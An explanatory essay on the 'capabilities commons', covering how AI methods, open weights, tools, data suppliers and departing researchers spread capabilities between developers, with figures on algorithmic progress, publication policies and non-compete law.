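# The Capabilities Commons: How One Developer's AI Work Speeds Up the Whole Field

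## What AI developers share and why it is called a commons

Companies that develop artificial intelligence compete for customers, staff and investors, but they also build on one another's work. The clearest case is the Transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers openly published in 2017 and that became the basis of the language models Google's rivals now sell. OpenAI used it for GPT-2, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its V3 model almost six years later. DeepSeek had changed a fair amount, including how the model splits its work among specialised parts and how it keeps track of word order. Even so, the two models are not very different as algorithms, according to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Google's rivals paid for their own chips and data and for the work of getting the design to run well, but Google had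 paid for the original research.

The same essay gives a rough estimate of the Transformer's advantage, based on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study that compared small Transformers with small LSTMs, the older design that the Transformer displaced. In training runs of $10^{15}$ FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation), the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. In runs thirty times as large, it was 26 times as efficient. Both sizes are tiny compared with the runs used to train commercial models, so these figures are better evidence that the advantage grows with scale than of how large it is today.

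Capabilities are what an AI system can do, as distinct from how safely or reliably it behaves. A frontier developer, or leading lab, is a company whose best models are at or near the highest capability level of the day. Economists use "spillover" for a benefit that one organisation's research gives to others who did not pay for it, such as what Google's rivals gained from the Transformer paper. "Capabilities commons" is a descriptive label for the stock of methods, tools, know-how and usable model outputs that many developers draw on, whoever produced them.

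A developer's work can have a large spillover without making a large difference, because others might soon have done the same work. Suppose Google's researchers had never published the Transformer paper, and a university group had arrived at the same design eighteen months later. The paper's counterfactual effect (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it) would then be eighteen months of earlier use, plus whatever people built in that time because they had it, which is much less than the full effect of the Transformer design. Nobody knows the true figure, because nobody can rerun 2017, and most arguments about how much one developer speeds up the field have the same problem.

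### Knowledge that use does not exhaust

The word "commons" has two senses in this debate. One is a pool of knowledge. The economics behind this sense goes back to Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which sorts goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use stops another person from using it, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Rivalry depends on the good itself, while excludability depends on technology and law. For example, copying a computer program costs almost nothing, but encryption or copyright may prevent it.

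Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers. It does not need to design the drive again. If it also doubles the hours it spends on design, and gets a 30-megabyte drive out of them, the storage it sells each year triples. In symbols, let $X$ stand for the rival inputs (factories, workers), $A$ for the non-rival ones (designs), and $F$ for output. Then for any multiple $\lambda$ greater than 1

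$$F(A, \lambda X) = \lambda F(A, X), \qquad F(\lambda A, \lambda X) > \lambda F(A, X).$$

Doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output, and doubling everything more than doubles it.

In AI, the training method corresponds to the design and the data centre to the factory. A second data centre can use the method without further research, even if it belongs to a competitor. Romer treats spillovers as incomplete excludability, meaning that the inventor keeps some of the benefit and loses the rest. Both parts matter to his argument. If a firm could keep none of the benefit, it would have no commercial reason to do research.

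Romer contrasts a design with a skill, such as the ability to add. A skill is tied to a person, who can't be in two places at once, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. AI research has plenty of both. A published method is a design in Romer's sense, while knowing how to get a huge training run to finish without trouble is much closer to a skill.

The word "commons" came from the study of shared natural resources. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, and Charlotte Hess, who directed a digital library on the subject, applied it to knowledge in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2007). They use it for any resource that a group shares and that gives rise to social dilemmas, from the family refrigerator to the atmosphere. They acknowledge that knowledge fits awkwardly. One boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the next boat, but most knowledge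 is "relatively nonsubtractive", and the more people share a useful piece of it, the better off the group is. Overuse is therefore typically less of a threat to knowledge than enclosure, where someone restricts access to what used to be open. An AI developer that stops publishing its methods is doing something similar. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the comparison with traditional commons but insists that the two kinds are fundamentally different.

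Ostrom's tradition also distinguishes a commons in the strict sense, which has a community with boundaries and rules of its own, from an open-access resource, which anyone may take from. Garrido-Merchán (2026) restates this distinction for AI in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. The label "capabilities commons" blurs it, since much of what AI developers share is open access. Licences and terms of service govern some of it, but no group of developers jointly decides who may use a published training method or what users owe in return.

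### Time that progress uses up

The other sense of "commons" goes back to resources that people can ruin. An earlier article, *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003), traces the idea to two economists of the 1950s, H. Scott Gordon and Anthony Scott, who worked out what happens in a fishery where nobody limits the catch. Each fisher weighs their own costs against their own revenue and ignores the effect on everyone else's catch. Together they take more fish than the stock can sustain, and more than would be most profitable. The biologist Garrett Hardin called this the "tragedy of the commons" in 1968, using a pasture as his example.

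Some people who worry about AI see time as the shared resource, like the fish in a fishery. They believe humanity has a limited period to prepare for powerful AI, meaning systems that could cause a catastrophe if their makers lose control of them or somebody misuses them. Preparation includes technical safety research, laws, international agreements and public understanding. Every advance in capabilities shortens this period for everyone. The developer that makes the advance collects the revenue and prestige but bears only a small part of the harm from the lost preparation time.

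Rob Bensinger works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superhuman AI. In a post on X, quoted in a forum thread in April 2026, he listed faults of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. One was that it had supplied early money and talent to "two of the leading AI companies burning the commons", though he granted that he is usually a little sceptical about how much difference such people make, since someone else might have done the same work. He did not say there what the commons was. In a follow-up, in which he called the first post sloppy, he wrote more specifically that Anthropic, by pursuing AI that improves itself, "may burn years off of the remaining timeline". This is an opinion, and he offers no calculation for the "years". He also accused the company of "poisoning the commons"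 with its public messaging, so time is not the only thing he means by the word.

The comparison with a fishery is imperfect. Fish left in the sea breed, while time passes even if no developer speeds up progress. A developer's progress changes the date at which powerful AI arrives, and because nobody knows that date, nobody knows how many years are left. The years may also differ in value. If the most useful safety research needs models that are already close to the dangerous ones, losing an early year does less harm than losing a late one, and some early progress arguably did little harm. However, part of the preparation has to happen in sequence, because each insight or treaty builds on an earlier one, and adding people can't speed it up much. Nobody yet knows how much of the work is like that.

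The two senses of "commons" point to opposite remedies. In Romer's model, the market puts too little skilled labour into research, partly because a firm ignores the benefit that its discoveries bring to later researchers elsewhere, which is a reason to subsidise research and spread the results. In the fishery, too much effort goes into fishing because each fisher ignores the cost they impose on the others, which is a reason to limit fishing. A published AI method can add to the pool of knowledge and, if it brings powerful AI closer, also use up some of the time everyone has before powerful AI arrives. A lab that works in complete secrecy may use up that time without adding anything to what others know.

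### Software progress and effective compute

The usual unit for measuring how much a shared method speeds up AI development is training compute, the total amount of arithmetic a developer uses to train a model. Software progress means better algorithms or data that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as the company's much older GPT-3, but Epoch AI notes that it does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Hardware spending can't explain that difference. Most estimates of such gains are several-fold per year, but they are very uncertain.

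Researchers combine the two sources of progress in a single quantity:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{efficiency gain} \times \text{training compute}$$

Suppose a leader has 1,000 units of training compute, a follower has 100, and both use the same methods. The leader finds a technique that cuts the compute needed for any capability to a quarter, an efficiency gain of 4. Its effective compute rises to 4,000, meaning it can now train a model that would have taken 4,000 units with the old methods. If it keeps the technique secret, the follower stays at 100 and the gap widens from 10:1 to 40:1. If it publishes the technique, the follower's effective compute rises to 400 and the gap returns to 10:1.

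The most advanced developer stands at 4,000 whether or not it publishes, so publication does not immediately bring the first developer any closer to a dangerous level than the discovery itself did. Any further speedup comes later and indirectly. The follower may improve the technique and publish in turn, which gives the leader the improvement without the work of finding it, or the leader may hurry because its competitor is now stronger. If the number of developers who can reach the dangerous level also matters, publication does direct harm, because the follower is now four times closer to that level than it was.

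The Transformer results suggest that a freely available technique can help developers with more compute much more than others, although the example assumes that it helps everyone equally. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers multiplied effective compute by 6.3 at one scale and by 26 at 30 times that scale. If two developers at those scales both switched, the gap between them would grow from a factor of 30 in compute to a factor of about 124 in effective compute. It is unclear how far this holds for other techniques or at the scale of current models. The study's own experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and its estimates for large models extrapolate by five orders of magnitude.

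### What is shared and what stays private

The capabilities commons covers only some of what a developer needs. The table sorts the main inputs by Romer's two properties.

| Input | Can two developers use it at once? | Who can normally use it |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers and open-source code | Yes | Anyone |
| Open weights (a model's trained parameters, released for others to run and modify) | Yes | Anyone with suitable hardware, within the licence |
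| Outputs of a model on sale | Yes | Customers, within the seller's terms |
| Unpublished methods | Yes | The developer, until staff leave or rivals work them out |
| A researcher's skill | No | Whoever employs that person |
| Curated training data | Yes | The developer, or those who buy it |
| Weights of unreleased models | Yes | The developer |
| Chips, electricity and money | No | Whoever owns or rents them |

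Chips are private in a different way from unpublished methods and unreleased weights. Garrido-Merchán describes the clusters of specialised processors behind frontier models as available to only a handful of firms and states, and two companies cannot run different training jobs on the same processor at the same moment, even if its owner wanted to share it. Methods and weights are information, so they stay private only while someone guards them, and that doesn't always work for long. For example, DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before it answers), within months and with less training compute, although OpenAI had not published its method.

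Know-how is partly rival and partly non-rival. When a researcher changes employers, the old employer loses their working hours and skill, which are rival. The researcher also takes the memory of which experiments worked, which is non-rival because the old employer keeps it too. Much of this know-how is tacit knowledge, which people carry and papers do not fully record, so a developer can read every paper in the field and still lack some of it.

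The Epoch AI essay argues that better data, and not only better algorithms, may account for a large part of the measured progress in software. Developers buy or make much of their data and don't share it, so a large part of that progress may not be common property. According to the essay, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, which supplies it, has had revenue of over a billion. The essay also calls it clearly false that all labs have equally good software at any given time, an assumption its own author had made in earlier work. If data does matter that much, a follower gains less from reading the literature than the history of the Transformer suggests. A follower can recover some of the difference by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one.

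People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether the sharing is welcome. The essay lists several things that people expect from a runaway acceleration of AI, including the end of most cancers, a century of technological progress in a decade, and human extinction. People who give most weight to the first two can welcome the quick spread of methods because it brings cures sooner and keeps one company from holding all the power. For those who fear extinction, it leaves less time to prepare, though whether any single developer could save that time by holding back is disputed. Some dangers also depend on who has the technology, not just when it arrives. For example, Epoch AI argues that if efficiency gains are easy to copy, then shortly after frontier models become good enough to help a novice make a biological weapon, novices will have enough compute to train such a model themselves.

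## Published research, open weights and shared tools

A new method usually gets from one company's lab into general use in four steps. Its inventors publish it, others rebuild it to check that it works, someone adds a dependable version to a free software library, and eventually engineers use it by default. The Transformer went through all four steps in about three years.

### From a paper to the default

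Before 2017, language models were usually LSTMs, which work through a text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. Training them is slow because the computer must finish each word before it starts the next. For each word, the Transformer calculates how relevant the other words in the passage are and draws on the most relevant ones, a step called attention. Because it doesn't rely on a running summary, it can do this for every word at once during training, which suits chips that carry out many calculations in parallel.

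In June 2017, eight Google researchers described the design in "Attention Is All You Need" and released their code. They presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages. Within a few years, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* points out, many people expected this technical improvement in machine translation to lead to general AI. Google can hardly have foreseen in 2017 how much its work would help its future rivals.

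In 2018 Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, published a line-by-line working version of the Transformer in PyTorch, a free programming framework from Facebook. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design the same year. Rebuilding a method takes much less work than inventing it, and it shows which claims are accurate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that papers proposing an improvement tend to report significantly larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others. For example, rotary encoding, a way of representing word order, made training 70% more efficient in one comparison, 10–30% in tests by the research group EleutherAI, and 44% in tests by Gundlach and colleagues.

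Leaving details out of a paper slows attempts to reproduce the work but often doesn't stop them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics with limited public information came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months of its release.

Software libraries then removed most of the remaining work of using a Transformer. In late 2018, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and code, released a PyTorch version of BERT, an early Transformer model from Google. It later expanded this into a library called Transformers. PyTorch added a ready-made Transformer component in 2019. After that, a student could use the design without understanding every line of the original paper, and researchers who proposed a new design had to show that it beat a Transformer.

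Some methods take much longer to spread. As a Transformer generates text, it stores a record of the words so far to avoid processing them again, and for a large model this takes a lot of memory. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, shrinks the record by having several parallel attention calculations share parts of it. Its inventor, Noam Shazeer, tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not much of a problem, so the benefit was easy to miss. According to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, it became crucial as models grew, and developers used it in PaLM, Falcon and StarCoder, three large models from different organisations.

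### From DeepSeek to larger companies

Methods also spread from developers with less compute to developers with more. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about a tenth of a speculative figure for OpenAI's o1. Two of DeepSeek's methods, MLA and GRPO, have become well known.

MLA (multi-head latent attention) deals with the same memory problem as multi-query attention. It compresses the record of earlier words into a much smaller set of numbers, from which the model recovers what it needs. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 with its V2 model.

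GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a method for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The trainer needs to know whether an attempt was better than expected. The usual way to find out was to train another model, often about as large as the first, to predict the score. GRPO does without this model. It has the language model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the others. If answer $i$ in a group of $G$ gets the score $r_i$, its advantage is

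$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model answers a maths problem four times and gets it right once. The right answer scores 1 and the others score 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards the right one. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

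DeepSeek published GRPO in early 2024. Alibaba, a much larger company, used it for its Qwen2.5-Math models later that year, and Nvidia used it for reasoning models in 2025. There is less evidence that other developers have adopted MLA. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge listed it among the bigger architectural changes that large labs had begun to adopt, but his example was DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their flagship models, so outsiders can't tell whether they use either method.

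Epoch AI suggests why a developer with less compute might find such methods first. Scarcity pushes it to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while a developer with training runs many times larger loses more when an idea fails. But testing ideas also takes compute, and many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

Copying still takes time and research. A developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would have made more progress by then. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that a published result spares them only part of the research.

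### A few ideas with most of the gain

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from data on past language models, that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which methods were responsible. If the progress came from hundreds of small improvements, no single paper would matter much.

They began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (a simple calculation inside the network) improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and changes to the schedule that sets how fast the model learns improved it by less than 5%.

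Even these figures were too high when taken together. Multiplying the separate gains of four components predicted a combined gain of 3.43, but reverting all four at once made a difference of only 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in the car it was made for, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed.

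They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text. For each design they fitted a curve

$$L - L_0 = k\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error, $L_0$ the error that no model could remove, $C$ the training compute and $k$ a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ tells how quickly the error falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If we set the two errors equal and solve for the compute that the LSTM needs, the Transformer's efficiency gain turns out to grow in proportion to

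$$C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{\,0.39}.$$

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. This is why the advantage was 6.3 at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 at $3 \times 10^{16}$ in the paper's original version. The revised figures are 7.9 and 29.

The other change whose value grew with scale was in how developers divided a compute budget between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that this left models trained on too little text. By the revised paper's estimate, correcting the mistake gave a 3.7-fold gain at the largest budgets of 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain and the smaller improvements together gave 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold.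 Because gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two big changes account for 88% of the total. Researchers at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind made both discoveries, and both papers were free to read.

The totals are much less certain than the experiments because they rely on extrapolating curves from small runs up to $10^{22}$ or $10^{23}$ FLOP. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the measured result at $10^{16}$ FLOP, gives 2023 totals ranging from 485 to 35,860. The researchers also found very little literature on scaling up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats it as conclusively shown that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. That seems likely, but experiments this small don't show it conclusively.

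Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parts for each word, double efficiency at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies as further evidence that such gains can grow with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP, so the estimates differ widely.

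A later experiment conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that methods matter most. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models had cut it by 3.7. But their oldest recipe is GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and they chose the best balance of model size and amount of text for every combination. Their comparison therefore leaves out both large changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified.

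Patel and Han also warn that clean data may matter less for large models, which have room for poorer text. Some improvements in methods would hardly show up in their test, because they mainly keep very large training runs from breaking down.

Everything in their experiment was public, so it also gives a rough measure of how fast part of the capabilities commons improved. They combined each year's recipe with its dataset and found that efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over six years this comes to a factor of about 15, so the public package of 2025 needed roughly a fifteenth of the compute of the 2019 package. This result holds for small models on fairly easy tests.

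Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that such methods help large developers far more than small ones. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might bring only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from a decade of better hardware. Developers at the frontier would have gained a factor in the thousands or tens of thousands.

Such a method also becomes harder to keep undiscovered as compute grows. Forethought argues that if nobody had found the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that somebody would soon notice. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage was already about 91-fold at the compute Google used when it introduced the design, and that it grows with larger training runs. If this is right, holding back a discovery delays others less when everyone's compute is growing quickly. Forethought has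 no direct evidence for this counterfactual, and it may still take years for someone to try a method, even if its advantage is easy to notice once they do.

### Weights, software and suppliers

An open-weight release provides the trained model itself, rather than a paper's description of how to train it. Recipients benefit from compute that someone else paid for, and they can examine the model's internals to see how it works. The release also reveals the architecture, because nobody can run the weights without knowing how the parts fit together. It usually doesn't include the training data or a complete training recipe, though a few groups publish those too, such as the non-profit Ai2 with its OLMo models.

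Developers also share progress through free software. Facebook created PyTorch, and Google created JAX, a competing framework. Both are free, and a developer that fixes a problem in either one can help everyone who uses it. FlashAttention, a free program that rearranges the attention calculation to suit a chip's memory, lets a model train faster without reducing the number of arithmetic operations. Measures based on training compute, including those of Gundlach and colleagues, don't count improvements of this kind, so they probably understate what developers gain from shared software.

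Companies that sell training material connect developers that share nothing directly. This matters more now that reinforcement learning makes up more of training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its models improved through later stages of training alone. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the result. An environment might contain a faulty program and tests that pass only once the model has fixed it.

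A supplier that builds environments for one developer learns what kinds of task improve a model. It can then build similar environments for the next customer, even if its contract forbids reselling the originals. Developers seem to take this risk seriously. After Meta bought nearly half of the data supplier Scale AI in June 2025, the press reported that Google and OpenAI, both customers, were cutting back their work with it. Because the contracts are private, outsiders can't easily tell how much similar material reaches several developers.

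### What developers keep back

When the Transformer paper came out, large companies published much of their best work. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, citing competition and safety. The same month, Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally doesn't publish research that makes AI systems better across the board, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. The policy also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell which motive matters more.

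Google DeepMind was slower to restrict publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had tightened its rules, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher from the report who could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers for general use now. According to *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind responded that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that, under the rules, researchers learned early on what they could publish.

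Both accounts can be true. If most of the progress comes from a few papers, a company can publish hundreds and still withhold the ones that matter most to its rivals. The six-month embargo may make only a modest difference, since outsiders took about that long to come close to AlphaFold 2. Papers that are never published are a greater loss, and nobody outside the company can count them.

Developers have changed their policies on open weights in both directions, according to Epoch AI. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models. Meta then reportedly discussed dropping the open release of its largest Llama 4 model in favour of a closed one, and by April 2026 it was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed at first and offer open versions "eventually". Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's open release of R1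 as a motive. Alibaba, which had released many open models, has shown signs of moving towards closed ones.

Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* attributes much of this to cost. As the cost of training a competitive model rises into the billions of dollars, a developer that gives its model away forgoes revenue it needs to train the next one. The post predicts that more companies will release small models that customers can adapt, and fewer will release models near the frontier. It also predicts that Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which release some of the leading open models, will come under financial pressure if they continue. Nvidia has a better reason to continue, because open models help it sell chips, but it could also stop if its models began to compete with those of its biggest customers.

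In 2026, Chinese companies were still releasing strong open-weight models, OpenAI and Google released smaller ones, and academics and non-profits published recipes, datasets and code. Outsiders could not get the training data or full training recipes for the leading American models. Much of the public work therefore came from developers with less compute, and the leading companies could read it without having to publish anything in return.

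### The argument over openness

The dispute over open weights has become political in the United States. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that once the weights are out, the developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models see this as an advantage, because no single company controls who may use them. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others say that extra scrutiny could protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI and Anthropic stand to gain from restrictions on open models, which is a reason to examine their argument carefully but doesn't show that it is wrong.

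Another argument for openness is that it helps research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for researchers, who can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. The essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* accepts the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, but argues that safety comes from correcting errors, so more of the best researchers should be able to look for those errors. It cites medicine and aviation, which became safer because people could challenge assumptions openly.

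The comparison with aviation works less well for released weights. Regulators can ground every aircraft of a type found to have a dangerous fault, but the developer of a faulty open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, not recall the copies that people already have. This matters little if the model could do only limited damage, but a great deal if it could help somebody make a biological weapon. The decision to release should therefore depend on the model, since a general rule for or against open weights would lead to badly wrong decisions in some cases.

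Publishing a method carries less immediate danger of misuse than releasing weights, because a paper is of little use to an attacker who can't pay for the training. But for people who worry about lost preparation time, a method that grows more valuable with scale is the most worrying thing to publish, because it most helps the developers closest to the frontier. For the same reason, publication spreads power less than its supporters hope.

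The essay's own answer is a publicly and privately funded research commons with enough compute and talent to work at the frontier. According to the essay, even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest labs, but this relative scarcity might push its researchers towards new designs. DeepSeek's record gives that idea some support. But if the commons found another method like the Transformer and published it, the largest labs would probably still benefit most.

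## Researchers who change employers

A method that a lab never publishes can still reach a rival if the people who developed it take jobs there. They can also bring tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi described in 1966 with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how inside organisations, lists what people in ordinary workplaces rarely write down: the reasons behind design decisions, past failures, and a team's conventions and rules of thumb.

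When a researcher leaves an AI lab, their knowledge of what failed may be the most valuable thing they take with them. Suppose a lab has ten ideas for making training cheaper, tests them all at equal cost, and finds that one works. A rival testing the same ten ideas in random order would need five or six tests on average to find it. A researcher who worked on the original tests and then joined the rival could name it on their first day, and could probably also say which ideas looked good on small models but failed on large ones. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute at AI labs goes to experiments, so the saving could be large.

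Other know-how concerns the big training runs. Partway through a run that takes months, the model's error may suddenly jump. The engineers then have to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved copy, or skip the text that seems to have caused the trouble. They may mention in a paper what they did, but somebody who has lived through several such jumps will recognise the next one sooner. Experienced researchers also have a sense of what is worth trying next, which is even harder to write down. Economists say a firm "learns by hiring" when recruits bring this kind of experience from their old employers.

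### Know-how and trade secrets

A departing researcher is not allowed to take source code or confidential documents. However, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains that trade-secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge and experience, and that non-disclosure agreements may protect specific information without stopping expertise from spreading. In AI, the line between experience and secrets is unclear. A researcher may remember that a certain kind of training becomes unstable on large models, which sounds like experience, and also the exact settings that fixed the problem, which sound more like a secret.

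A lawsuit between two AI companies shows how hard it is for an employer to stop knowledge from leaving with its staff. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had poached staff to get xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. According to the Daily Journal, she accepted that two employees had copied source code to their own devices, but found no indication that OpenAI had told or encouraged them to do so. Litigator Sarah Tishler, quoted by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, said xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets, not just that it hired people who might have taken them.

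xAI tried again with a complaint about a presentation that one of its engineers gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted what he knew, as Claims Journal reports in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). In June 2026 Lin dismissed this complaint too, without leave to amend it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her reasoning that employers could otherwise face liability whenever they asked candidates about past work. The ruling says nothing about whether OpenAI learned anything useful. It does suggest that a company can lawfully learn something from a rival's researcher in a job interview, even if it never hires them.

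### Why California matters

An employer can avoid these disputes with a non-compete clause, which bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for some time. Most American states enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). But in California, *Section 16600* of the Business and Professions Code (2024) voids, with few exceptions, any contract that restrains a person from practising a lawful profession. Under section 16600.5 of the same code, a void clause is unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed it, so a researcher who signed one in another state can invoke Californian law too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, so a researcher can leave one and start at another within days, without moving house.

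TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes reports that some senior researchers at Google DeepMind, which is based in London, faced a full year of paid leave during which they could not take another job. "That's forever in AI", one former employee said. Britain may limit such rules. Its business department, DBT, has invited views on several reforms, and its competition regulator, the CMA, favours banning noncompetes below a certain salary and capping their length above it. Leading AI researchers would presumably earn too much for the ban to cover them, so only the cap would apply to them.

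Two studies of the United States suggest that letting people change employers speeds up innovation overall, even though a firm that expects its staff to leave has less reason to invest in research. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, studied changes in state law and found that stricter enforcement of noncompetes raised research spending but kept inventors in their jobs and reduced the number of patents. An earlier version, *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, covers changes from 1991 to 2014 and estimates that an average-sized tightening reduced patents by 16–19%, weighted by how often later patents cite them. Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also found a loss, which was larger for the most novel patents. Frontier labs keep many of their methods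 secret instead of patenting them, so the percentage may not apply to them, though the direction probably does.

### Evidence from job records

Two recent studies follow AI workers directly, using employment histories collected by the company Revelio Labs. Both identify AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for keywords.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, started from about 535 million employment records in 58 countries. They mapped moves between listed companies within the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. Then they scored each company with PageRank, a measure that Google originally developed to rank web pages:

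$$PR_i = \frac{1-\alpha}{N} + \alpha \sum_j PR_j\,\frac{w_{ji}}{s_j}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies, $w_{ji}$ is the number of AI workers who moved from company $j$ to company $i$ that year, $s_j$ is the number who left $j$ for any company in the network, and $\alpha$ is a constant set to 0.85. If 100 AI workers leave a company and 10 of them join yours, your company gets a tenth of that company's score, multiplied by 0.85. A high score therefore means that a company attracts people from other high-scoring companies.

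The score predicted differences in company value that headcount did not. When a company's score rose by one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale), its enterprise value, roughly what it would cost to buy the whole business, was about 2.3% higher the following year. This estimate is based on 3,329 companies and allows for their assets, cash, and numbers of AI and other staff. The link with earnings was weaker and could be due to chance. The researchers also compared each company whose rank had jumped sharply with a similar company whose rank had not. The two groups had followed similar paths before the jump, but the companies that jumped were worth about 10% more in the years afterwards.

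The knowledge recruits brought could explain this, but so could good prospects, which attract skilled staff and investors at the same time. Li and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and they also acknowledge that financial results don't directly measure knowledge transfer.

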